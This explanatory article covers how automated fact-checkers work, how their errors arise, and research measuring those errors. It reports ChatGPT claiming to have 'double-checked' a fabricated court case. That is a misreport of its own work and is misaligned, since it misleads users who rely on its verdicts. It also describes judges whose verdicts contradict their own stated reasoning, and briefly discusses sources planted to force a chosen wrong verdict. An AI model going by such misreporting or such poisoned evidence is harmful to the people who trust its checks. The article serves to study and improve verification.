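# When the fact-checker is wrong: how errors in automated verification arise, spread and can be disclosed

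## What an automated verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated verifier is software that takes a claim, usually looks up evidence, and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. Developers attach verifiers to search engines and chatbots because language models, the programs that write the answers, produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A verifier can also be wrong, either by confirming a false claim or by rejecting a true one. In both cases, people who rely on it get a wrong answer that appears to have been checked.

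A well-documented early case comes from a US federal court. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, his lawyers responded with a filing that cited several court decisions in his favor, some of which did not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, had got them from ChatGPT. He also asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for a source, The New Republic reported, ChatGPT replied that "double-checking" had shown that the case "does indeed exist". The programmer Willison (2023) pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that ChatGPT had not double-checked the case and had no way to do so.

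The judge, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who signed the filing, and their firm. It would make a neater story if the false "yes" had caused the filing, but nobody can establish that. In May, Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before he relied on the cases. In June he told the court that he had asked only after it threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel found the two accounts contradictory and counted them as evidence of bad faith. The exchange itself is still verification at its barest: a false claim goes in, a verdict comes out, and no evidence comes in between. (Courts have not seen the last of this sort of trouble. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*,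 reported on a judge who removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.)

### From a text to a verdict

Most purpose-built verifiers look up evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to extract short claims from a text, retrieve evidence for each one, and mark each as supported or unsupported. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) adds a stage at each end. First, a person or program has to pick out the claims that can be checked, leaving out statements like "I woke up at 7 am today", for which there is no evidence to collect. After the verdict, a good system should also justify it, which takes more than listing the pages it found.

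An example shows how the stages fit together. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected language models' answers to questions about rumors that had circulated on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that there is normally a fee and added, among other things, that the number to call is 119.

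The verifier first splits that answer into atomic claims, which are statements that each contain one proposition and that a person could check without reading the rest. Niwa and colleagues used a small language model for this step. The model also replaces pronouns with names, restores times and comparisons that the sentence left implicit, and adds missing context. Whether a claim is true can depend on that context. For example, "To request an ambulance, call 119" is true in Japan and false in the United States, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell which country is meant.

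The next step is retrieval, in which a language model turns the claim into a search query. Ideally, the query uses words that would appear in a government release or news story and has enough detail to avoid similarly named people and places. Niwa and colleagues took the top 30 search results and kept at most ten pages per claim, all from a list of 1,397 vetted web domains. Some systems trim further, such as the pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which cuts pages into chunks and keeps the five that seem most relevant. The remaining passages form the evidence packet, which is all the verifier reads before it judges. With a ten-page limit, it never reads the page ranked eleventh, even if that page would have settled the question.

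The next step is to judge the claim against the retrieved passages. The claim was that calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee, but according to one passage, ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing. The passage contradicts the claim, so the label is "refuted" as of February 15, 2026. The label includes a date because the government could introduce a fee later. Niwa and colleagues, who were building a test for verifiers, used human annotators for this step, but in a working verifier a language model does the judging.

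That model needs rules, such as those in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). The judging model may answer "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim, and a passage that contradicts any material part refutes all of it. A measurement from another year does not by itself refute a claim about this year. A missing step in the reasoning counts as unknown, not false, and the model must not fill the gap from memory. An example in *SEVA* (2026) shows why the rule about parts matters. The claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source describes 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The verifier should reject the claim even though the number of participants is correct.

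In the last step, the verifier labels the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses three labels: supports, refutes, and not enough information. Other systems use only "supported" and "not supported", so a claim that the evidence contradicts gets the same label as a claim that the evidence never mentions. If a program then treats every "not supported" claim as false, it will discard true claims just because the search found no evidence about them.

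Components like this are now common, though users may not notice them. Search engines that write an answer above the links need some way to check it, and Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers how the company checks the accuracy of responses and links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Fact-checking bots reply with a verdict when someone on social media asks about a post. Reference checkers such as *SEVA* test whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Chatbots can also use a verifier to check their own output. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* describes a "Double-check response" feature in Google's chatbot Gemini, which runs a Google search and highlights statements in green, in orange or not at all, depending on how similar they are to what the search found. Some drafts go through a verifier before any reader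 sees them, and *Stick to What You Know* uses one on a model's own text to build training data.

### False acceptance, false rejection and abstention

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it confirms a false claim, and a false rejection when it rejects a true one. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous, because some researchers use "positive" for a claim that passes and others use it for a claim that the system flags.

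Suppose that a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 false. The numbers are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True claims** | 72 (correct) | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
| **False claims** | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 (correct) | 20 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that get through: 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of true claims that the verifier turns away: 8 out of 80, or 10%. Each rate has its own denominator, and that is why a single accuracy figure tells so little. This verifier is right 87 times out of 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a program that accepted everything would be right 80 times and catch nothing. (How much any one verdict is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are false before anyone checks.)

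In the ambulance example, a verifier could make both kinds of error by misreading the same passage. In Japan, treatment at the hospital may cost money even though the ambulance ride is free. A verifier that mistook a passage about hospital fees for one about ambulance fees would accept the false claim that calling an ambulance normally costs money and reject the true claim that the call is free.

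A verifier can also abstain, or decline to decide, usually with the label "not enough information". In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026), a small model called MiniCheck estimates the probability that a given document supports each atomic fact. The system uses these probabilities to label the fact supported, refuted or uncertain, and an uncertain label triggers a web search. A weakness of any such scheme is that a low probability of support can mean either that the document contradicts the fact or that it is about something else.

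A verifier can also lower both error rates by abstaining. Say the verifier in the table declines to judge ten claims: two of its five false acceptances, four of its eight false rejections, and four that it would have got right. It now accepts 3 false claims out of 20 and rejects 4 true claims out of 80, so the two rates fall to 15% and 5%. It may be a better verifier, but somebody still has to deal with the ten undecided claims. A verifier that always abstained would make neither error and be useless. The two error rates therefore mean little without the abstention rate and a note on whether the undecided claims stayed in the denominators. *Stick to What You Know*, for instance, leaves claims labelled "Not known" out of its count of supported claims and out of the percentage.

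### Why "supported" is not the same as "true"

All of this assumes that someone knows which claims are true, but the verifier can only check whether its evidence packet supports the claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this narrower question into an explicit test. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out is attributable to a passage that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. The passage doesn't include his age, but it is easy to calculate from the two dates.

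If the page had misprinted the year of birth as 1942, the same subtraction would give 26. A verifier reading that page would accept the false claim that Harrison was 26 and reject the true claim that he was 25, without making any mistake in reading or arithmetic. If a second website had copied its date from the first, the verifier would find two sources in agreement but have no better grounds for its verdict. Rashkin and colleagues say that their test does not judge whether a statement is factual, which would take a separate check on the quality of the source.

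Guo and colleagues describe the same limit in fact-checking. Most systems are built on the assumption that their source, such as Wikipedia or search results, is trustworthy, and in practice they count a claim as true if it agrees with that source. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". That seems right, though the better labels help only if the user sees them, since a green highlight could mean either "supported" or "true".

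In the *Mata* case, Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions order as an appendix, so the fake text is now part of a genuine court document. In it, an appeals court rules that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline for suing it. A verifier that cuts documents into chunks could retrieve a page of the appendix without the pages that expose it as fake, and correctly find that the passage supports the claim that the court ruled this way. Checking the opinion's citations might not help, since *Varghese* cites several other decisions that do not exist, and another of the fakes, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. People can make similar mistakes. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, though they caught the error themselves.

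A source that was accurate when written can also mislead once it is out of date. A page that correctly named a company's chief executive last year will still support the claim that she holds the job after she has left.

### How a wrong verdict can be worse than none

A reader who sees an unchecked claim knows that nobody has checked it, and so has a reason to look it up if it matters. A verdict of "supported" removes that reason, whether or not the verdict is correct.

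Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how much they would have checked without the verifier. A careful reader who looks up nine claims in ten, and spots every falsehood she looks up, would miss on average two of the 20 false claims in the table. If she trusts the verifier completely instead, she misses five. A more casual reader who looks up only half of the claims would miss ten on his own, so the verifier clearly helps him, although he would have caught about half of the five false claims it misses. The break-even point is a reader who looks up three claims in four. These figures are crude, because nobody spots every falsehood and few people stop checking altogether, but they suggest that a mediocre verifier does most harm where the checking used to be good. Experiments are needed to measure how far people actually stop checking.

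The *Mata* record contains a human version of the problem. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, read none of the decisions it cited. He said he had no reason to doubt them because they came from Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than twenty-five years. Schwartz had searched for the full *Varghese* opinion and failed to find it. He testified that he put such gaps down to other causes, perhaps an unpublished decision or an appeal, because "I was not looking at it from that point of view". Castel did not accept that as an excuse, and Schwartz had a strong motive to play down what he knew. But the reasoning he described is familiar. Someone who takes a claim as settled will tend to blame a failed search on the search instead of doubting the claim.

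False rejections are harder for readers to notice. If a program deletes every sentence that its verifier rejects, the eight true claims in the table disappear from the text, and a reader has no way of knowing they were there. She can at least look up a false sentence that is still on the page.

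## Where in the process a wrong verdict arises

FEVER, a collection of test claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia, includes the false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran this claim through a verifier. The search found a sentence that describes the holiday as honoring exactly those contributions, and the judging model concluded in its written reasoning that this refutes the claim. The model then entered "supported" as its verdict. A final check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", so the verifier abstained even though it had found the evidence it needed to reject the claim.

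An accuracy score would record one error here without showing that the search had worked. A developer who wrongly blamed the search could spend months improving it and still get this claim wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore saved what each stage passed to the next. They tested 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims were written to fool verifiers, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which collects real claims that professional fact-checkers had ruled on. The judge in their main test was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

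### From the claim to the evidence packet

The first stage turns the claim into a search query, and it goes wrong when the claim and the evidence use different words. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* gives the example of a social media post along the lines of "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The post shares no words with the scientific abstract that supports it, so the search returned an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature and the verifier abstained needlessly, returning "not enough information". A claim that uses "inhibits" can fail in the same way if the paper uses "suppresses".

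Retrieval takes the query and returns a ranked list of passages, up to 40 in the system that Pavlíček and colleagues built. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, dense search compares numerical representations of meaning, and hybrid search merges the two rankings. For 25 of 128 claims with known evidence in Wikipedia, keyword search alone missed evidence that hybrid search found.

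A search can also return evidence about a similar but different result. In another example from *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a verifier checked the true claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a snippet about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, and the verifier rejected the claim. If the claim had wrongly given the figure as 70%, the same snippet could have led the verifier to accept it.

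Selection then cuts the list down to the evidence packet, here at most eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented claim, that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a similarity ranking may well leave it out, and then the judge can't reach a verdict without guessing. Searching again can make things worse, because a new passage may push out one that the judge needed.

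The order of the passages may matter too. When the researchers switched off the program that re-sorts the search results, the judge received the same passages for 99 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. Some of that drop is probably noise, since the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when given the same request again.

To see what goes wrong after the search, Pavlíček and colleagues made searching almost trivial. They built small stores that held only the evidence annotators had picked out: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Of the 293 claims, 228 had annotated evidence, and a single hybrid search retrieved all of it for 226 of them. The verifier still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which it had received the complete evidence.

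### The judge

The judge in this system returns a verdict, a label marking each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, a confidence level for each label, and an explanation of its reasoning.

The most common error was abstention. The verifier answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had considered settled, and the packet was complete for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which the rules that run afterwards changed to an abstention.

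| Source of the abstention | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Part of the evidence did not reach the judge | 1 |
| Judge | It did not infer the verdict from a fact that seems incompatible with the claim | 5 |
| Judge | It left an unusual phrase unresolved | 2 |
| Judge | It did not count a satirical or fabricated origin as a refutation | 4 |
| Judge | It did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |
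| Rules | The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rules | The verdict was right, but the judge had marked no passage as backing it | 3 |
| Rules | A second check on who said what withheld the verdict | 8 |
| Rules | The judge declared a conflict without passages on both sides | 2 |

(The split between judge and rules comes straight from the saved replies. The finer causes are less certain, because Anthropic's model Claude proposed them and no independent person checked them.)

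Some of the judge's abstentions look like plain failures, such as not dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage. Others are arguable. For example, one passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. The judge's abstention is defensible, since a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site, and the judge abstained on the grounds that this did not settle whether the event had happened, though a human fact-checker would normally call such a claim false.

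The annotators labeled 26 of the 33 claims false and seven true. If the verifier had only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", the 26 would have counted as correct rejections and the seven as false rejections. So the same behavior can look like excessive caution or good performance, depending on which labels the developer chose.

A larger judge does not necessarily abstain less. Annotators had marked 215 of the 293 claims as supported or refuted. When ten models read identical packets, each returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of those 215. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest count, 17, while the 27- and 122-billion models from the same family had 37 and 28. Nobody checked whether those packets were complete. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a companion study by the same group, supplied the annotated evidence, mixed with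 passages about other claims, and found a similar pattern. The 9-billion model was right on 186 of 300 claims and the 27-billion model on 156, because the larger model abstained far more often.

Judges also err in the other direction and accept a claim because a passage is about the right subject. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, traced one cause to training. Developers need examples of "not enough information", and an easy way to make them is to replace the evidence with an empty marker. A small verifier trained this way learned to recognize the marker. It scored perfectly on similar examples, but on 54 near-misses, passages related to the claim that did not settle it, it recognized none as insufficient and mostly answered "supported". The same model trained on near-misses recognized about 69%. If the claim is false and the verifier answers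 "supported" on a near-miss, it has accepted a false claim, and the passage shown with the verdict will look relevant to anyone who only skims it.

### The rules that check the verdict

The last stage uses the judge's reply to decide whether to keep or replace the verdict. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the only possible replacement is "not enough information". The idea is sensible because a verifier should abstain if it can't point to a passage that supports its verdict.

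With the small stores, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten of these had been right, five had been wrong and became correct abstentions, and nine were wrong both before and after. Nearly all of the losses were on the real-world claims from AVeriTeC, where the number of correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65, below the 66 that a program would have scored by always answering "refuted".

One rule caused most of these errors. When a claim contains a reporting verb such as "said" or "announced", the rule triggers a second check on whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when. It triggered this check for the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. Someone who saw only the final verdicts would have blamed an overcautious judge.

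The rules were more useful in the Labor Day case than that tally suggests. In five cases the judge concluded "refuted" in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. All five claims were false, so without the rule the verifier would have confirmed five falsehoods. Pavlíček and colleagues count a change from "supported" to "not enough information" as neutral in such cases, because abstaining on a false claim is also an error. For a user, though, an abstention is much better than a false acceptance.

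A better rule might take the verdict from the judge's markings on the individual passages. It would have given the right answer in all five cases. The same contradiction occurred 27 times in total, across eight of the ten judges, and this rule would have given the right verdict in 19 of those 27 cases. But in the other eight, it would have given a wrong verdict where the existing rule abstained.

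### The same claims against full collections

A verifier in real use has to search far more than 46 well-chosen passages. Pavlíček and colleagues reran the same claims, with the same model and packet size, against 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

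When the verifier searched the full Wikipedia instead of the small stores, the loss in accuracy came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". Correct answers on those claims fell from 49 to 14. On the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the verifier got 101 right in both conditions, even though the search found less of the evidence in the full Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store had held nothing on the subject, which makes abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict after reading them. That fits what Qiu and colleagues found about near-misses. Some of these verdicts may also have been right, with the annotators having missed something, since nobody went back to check.

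Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cite web pages, the archive held every cited page for only 39, and the search put every cited page in the packet for only six. Over all three datasets, the verifier made 90 errors on claims with annotated evidence, up from 62. In 37 of the 90, some of that evidence was not in the collection, in 28 the search missed it, and in three the selection dropped it. These counts don't prove that missing pages caused the errors, because a different page might have served just as well. Correct verdicts also fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive. This may be partly because the small stores held annotators' tidy answers, while the archive held raw web pages.

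A more elaborate search did not recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches made roughly eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the simple search. It scored four points higher than the simple search on FEVER, six higher on AVeriTeC and five lower on FEVER 2.0, but all three differences could be due to chance. The researchers had already used these 293 claims while developing the system, so they also tested both methods on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent scored 1.5 points lower than the simple search, again within the margin of error.

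### Is the search or the judge the bottleneck?

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that models reason well enough about evidence but are limited by their access to the right information.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025, on more than 6,000 claims rated by the US fact-checking organization PolitiFact. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information". Its score was macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the six ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines how often the model is right when it uses that rating with what share of the claims with that PolitiFact rating it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

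Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers then gave the models the most similar summaries from a database of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* highlights the result for OpenAI's o3-mini, which rose from 0.27 to 0.90. GPT-4o with web search rose from 0.76 to 0.92.

However, each of these summaries ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries given to the model included the one about that claim. A model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its rating. The score of 0.90 therefore shows how well a model can use an existing fact-check, which is useful because false claims often recur. It is little evidence of how well the model would judge a new claim from raw evidence.

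Copying was also difficult for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which reached only 0.38 when given six summaries. Poor access to information is unlikely to explain that score. When the matching summary was missing, the models seldom gave the correct answer, "not enough information".

Other researchers try to keep the answer out of the evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) drops results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and restricts its searches to pages published before the claim. Later pages may report the outcome. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) found that a model scored 78.2% on AVeriTeC claims with only the evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the dated evidence being sparser.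 The difference was negligible on a second dataset, where few pages postdated the claims.

A fairer test of the bottleneck keeps the judge fixed and changes only the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* did this with two Llama models on four datasets, and annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points over retrieved evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, got 81.0% of 63 AVeriTeC claims right with no evidence at all, 38.1% with passages from a keyword search, and 87.3% with the annotated evidence. Letting it ask for a second search raised the 38.1% only to 47.6%. (The 81.0% probably owes something to memory, since these are old claims with published fact-checks. In a test of a different model, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in each claim with placeholders, and the share of true claims that the model recognized as true fell from 42% to 13%.)

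The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pavlíček and colleagues found that most errors arose after the search, but they designed that experiment so that the search could hardly fail. With full collections, at least some of the annotated evidence was missing in 68 of their 90 errors on claims that had such evidence. DeVerna and colleagues compared models that had no evidence with models that were given the answer, so it is unsurprising that information made the difference. For a verifier that searches the open web, the search is probably the larger problem. But if the results with the small stores carry over, a small judge would still be wrong on between a fifth and a third of claims even with a perfect search.

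### When the evidence itself is at fault

All of the stages can work as designed and still produce a wrong verdict if the evidence is bad.

In the simplest case, the collection being searched contains the falsehood, like the court record with the invented *Varghese* opinion in its appendix. A search for a false claim is likely to find pages that repeat it, because they use the same words. Copies make the problem worse because they agree with each other without adding evidence. A page that seems to confirm a claim may also have taken it from the place where the claim first appeared, which makes the sourcing circular.

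Filters can catch some of this. The fake-news detector described in *RAEGNet* (2026) excludes the page being checked, reposts on the same site and near-identical copies. A rewritten version on another site would presumably get through. Dates could help separate an original from its copies, but many pages lack a reliable one. Lu and Setiawan found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of 5,565 pieces of AVeriTeC evidence.

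The next fault is treating a failed search as proof that something does not exist. A reference checker that finds no record of a paper may call the paper invented when its database doesn't cover the journal. How much a failed search proves depends on how complete the collection is. In the *Mata* case, the failure to find the *Varghese* opinion was excellent evidence that it didn't exist, because legal databases hold nearly all published federal appeals decisions, and Schwartz was wrong to explain it away. In the AVeriTeC archive, which lacked at least one cited page for 60 of 99 claims, a failed search proves almost nothing. A verifier that treats failed searches the same way in both collections will either reject true claims or excuse false ones.

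When a search finds no relevant evidence, abstaining is usually the safe response, but judges don't always do so. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a decisive verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter judge did so on 21. Some of those verdicts may have been right from memory, but the passages provided gave no grounds for them.

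People also make this mistake. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. In May 2021, as Lu and Setiawan recount, it allowed the posts back because the possibility of a lab leak had begun to attract serious attention. "Not enough information" would have been a better label in 2020, and Facebook would not have had to reverse it.

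Finally, someone may plant sources on purpose. Unlike an ordinary error, a planted page targets a chosen claim, one where a false acceptance is worth the effort. A low error rate on ordinary test claims is therefore little evidence that a verifier can withstand planting. Pavlíček and colleagues did not test their verifier on text written to mislead it. The closest measured effect is the drop in Claude Opus 4.8's score from 81.0% to 38.1% when it was given keyword results, which nobody had planted. Some of that loss may be harmless abstention. Still, it shows that a strong model can do far worse with the wrong passages than with none, and planted passages would all push toward the same wrong verdict. Asking for a second source helps only if a different person wrote it, which a verifier usually cannot tell.

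## Measured error rates of automated fact-checkers

Researchers measure how often a verifier is wrong by running it on claims whose correct labels they already know and comparing its verdicts with those labels. The labels come from annotators who compared each claim with a passage or from professional fact-checkers who published a ruling on it.

Researchers also have to choose where the evidence comes from. They can supply a passage with each claim, which measures only how well the verifier judges what it reads, or they can have the verifier search for evidence. Searching tests the whole system, which is closer to what users get, but the result depends on what the search returned and is hard for others to reproduce. The choice can matter a lot, as it did for the verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues built.

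Chatbot developers also care about these error rates, because they use verifiers to grade their models. Two early grading methods, FActScore from 2023 and SAFE from 2024, split a chatbot's answer into short claims, check each one and report the share that pass. When the verifier wrongly passes or fails a claim, it raises or lowers the chatbot's grade.

### Errors in the answer key

The human labels can be wrong as well. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens, using 1,749 claims from 14 public test sets on subjects ranging from news to medicine and law. Each claim came with a document, and the verifier had to decide whether the document supported it. The researchers had already removed about 42% of the original examples because a language model judged them too unclear to check. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't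 specify what "this" is.

Examining a claim by hand took about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to pick out the suspicious ones. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and gave their reasons. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Language models then graded whether the reasons covered every part of the claim, whether the verdict followed from them, and whether each step was sound. Two of the researchers examined by hand each of the 344 cases that passed all three checks.

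Only 68 of the 344 were clear mistakes by the model. In 117 cases the original label was wrong, and in 159 the right answer was debatable, so 6.7% of the whole collection was mislabeled and 9.1% was ambiguous. The real shares are probably higher, because this method can't find a wrong label that all four models agreed with.

The ambiguous cases often involved small matters of background knowledge or precision. One depended on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Another type arises when a document gives a figure of 1000.3 and the claim rounds it to 1000. The researchers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 cases before they reviewed their disagreements.

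Most of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". After the cleaning, the number of claims labeled "unsupported" had fallen from about 870 to 693, while the number labeled "supported" had risen slightly, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous claims. Under the old labels, a verifier that correctly accepted a claim wrongly labeled "unsupported" was charged with a false acceptance. Bad labels therefore probably inflate published false acceptance rates more than false rejection rates. However, language models chose which labels people would review, and if those models lean towards "supported", they would mostly have found errors of this kind.

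Seo and colleagues tested 12 general language models and the specialized verifier MiniCheck. The before-and-after comparison excludes the four models that had helped find the errors. These six scored highest among the remaining nine verifiers. Scores are macro F1 out of 100, averaged here over two labels.

| Verifier | Score on old labels | Rank | Score on cleaned labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
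| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, R1-distilled | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

(An "R1-distilled" model has had extra training on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.)

MiniCheck appeared slightly better than OpenAI's much larger o1 on the old labels, but it is four points worse on the cleaned ones. I expect some of that change comes from the cleaning method.

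The researchers corrected or removed only labels that a strong model's output contradicted, which favors verifiers that reason like strong models. MiniCheck gained the least of the nine verifiers.

The scores on the 159 ambiguous claims support the same conclusion. Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while random guessing would score near 50. Scores that low would be very strange on ordinary claims, but these claims are in the set because strong models disagreed with their labels.

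A model's error rate also depends on its prompt. When the researchers added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of the 12 general models improved, and o1 performed best overall. A developer who writes a different prompt will therefore get a different rate.

Wrong labels matter more for the published error rates of better verifiers. Suppose a verifier disagrees with the labels on 10% of claims in a test where 6.7% of the labels are wrong. Its real error rate is 3.3% if it is right about every mislabeled claim, and 16.7% if it repeats every wrong label. The same uncertainty hardly matters for a verifier that disagrees with the labels 40% of the time. As verifiers improve, wrong labels make up more of their apparent errors, and eventually the test results cannot be used to distinguish a good verifier from an excellent one.

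### Wording, language and refusals

Most evaluations use English claims about politics, according to Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They collected 61,514 claims from 2007 to 2024 in 30 languages, along with fact-checkers' ratings. They then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73.3%, but it left 43% of the claims unclassified. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 62.7% accurate and left only 10.4% unclassified. These accuracy figures must exclude unclassified claims, because GPT-4o classified only 57% of the total. Counting every claim, GPT-4o was right on about 42% and Llama on about 56%. GPT-4o is still the better choice if a person will review the claims it leaves unclassified. Otherwise, Llama classifies more claims correctly, but it also gets more wrong.

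All five models did worse on claims that sound like facts than on claims that sound like opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the claims by their wording and classed 40% as factual-sounding. The result is unfortunate because people most want a verifier for plain factual statements. One possible reason is that these statements contain more names, dates and figures, any of which can be slightly off.

The models also did worse in languages that are underrepresented in this kind of research. Some of that gap may come from the labels. Fact-checkers in different countries use different rating scales, which the researchers had to convert to five categories. "Half-true", for instance, became "Partly False/Misleading". If a language's fact-checkers use a scale that converts badly, that language would look harder for the models than it is.

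Saju and colleagues also cite a 2023 test by Hoes and colleagues in which ChatGPT classified 72% of 12,784 statements correctly. It did better on true statements than on false ones, so its false acceptance rate was higher than its false rejection rate.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok, the chatbot built into X, and to a bot from the search company Perplexity. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

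Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds had found the same tendency.

To evaluate the verdicts, the researchers had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them.

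Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API, the interface for programmers, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. The API versions' agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The public bot may do worse because it has to answer quickly and briefly, or because the API versions answered later, when more evidence was online.

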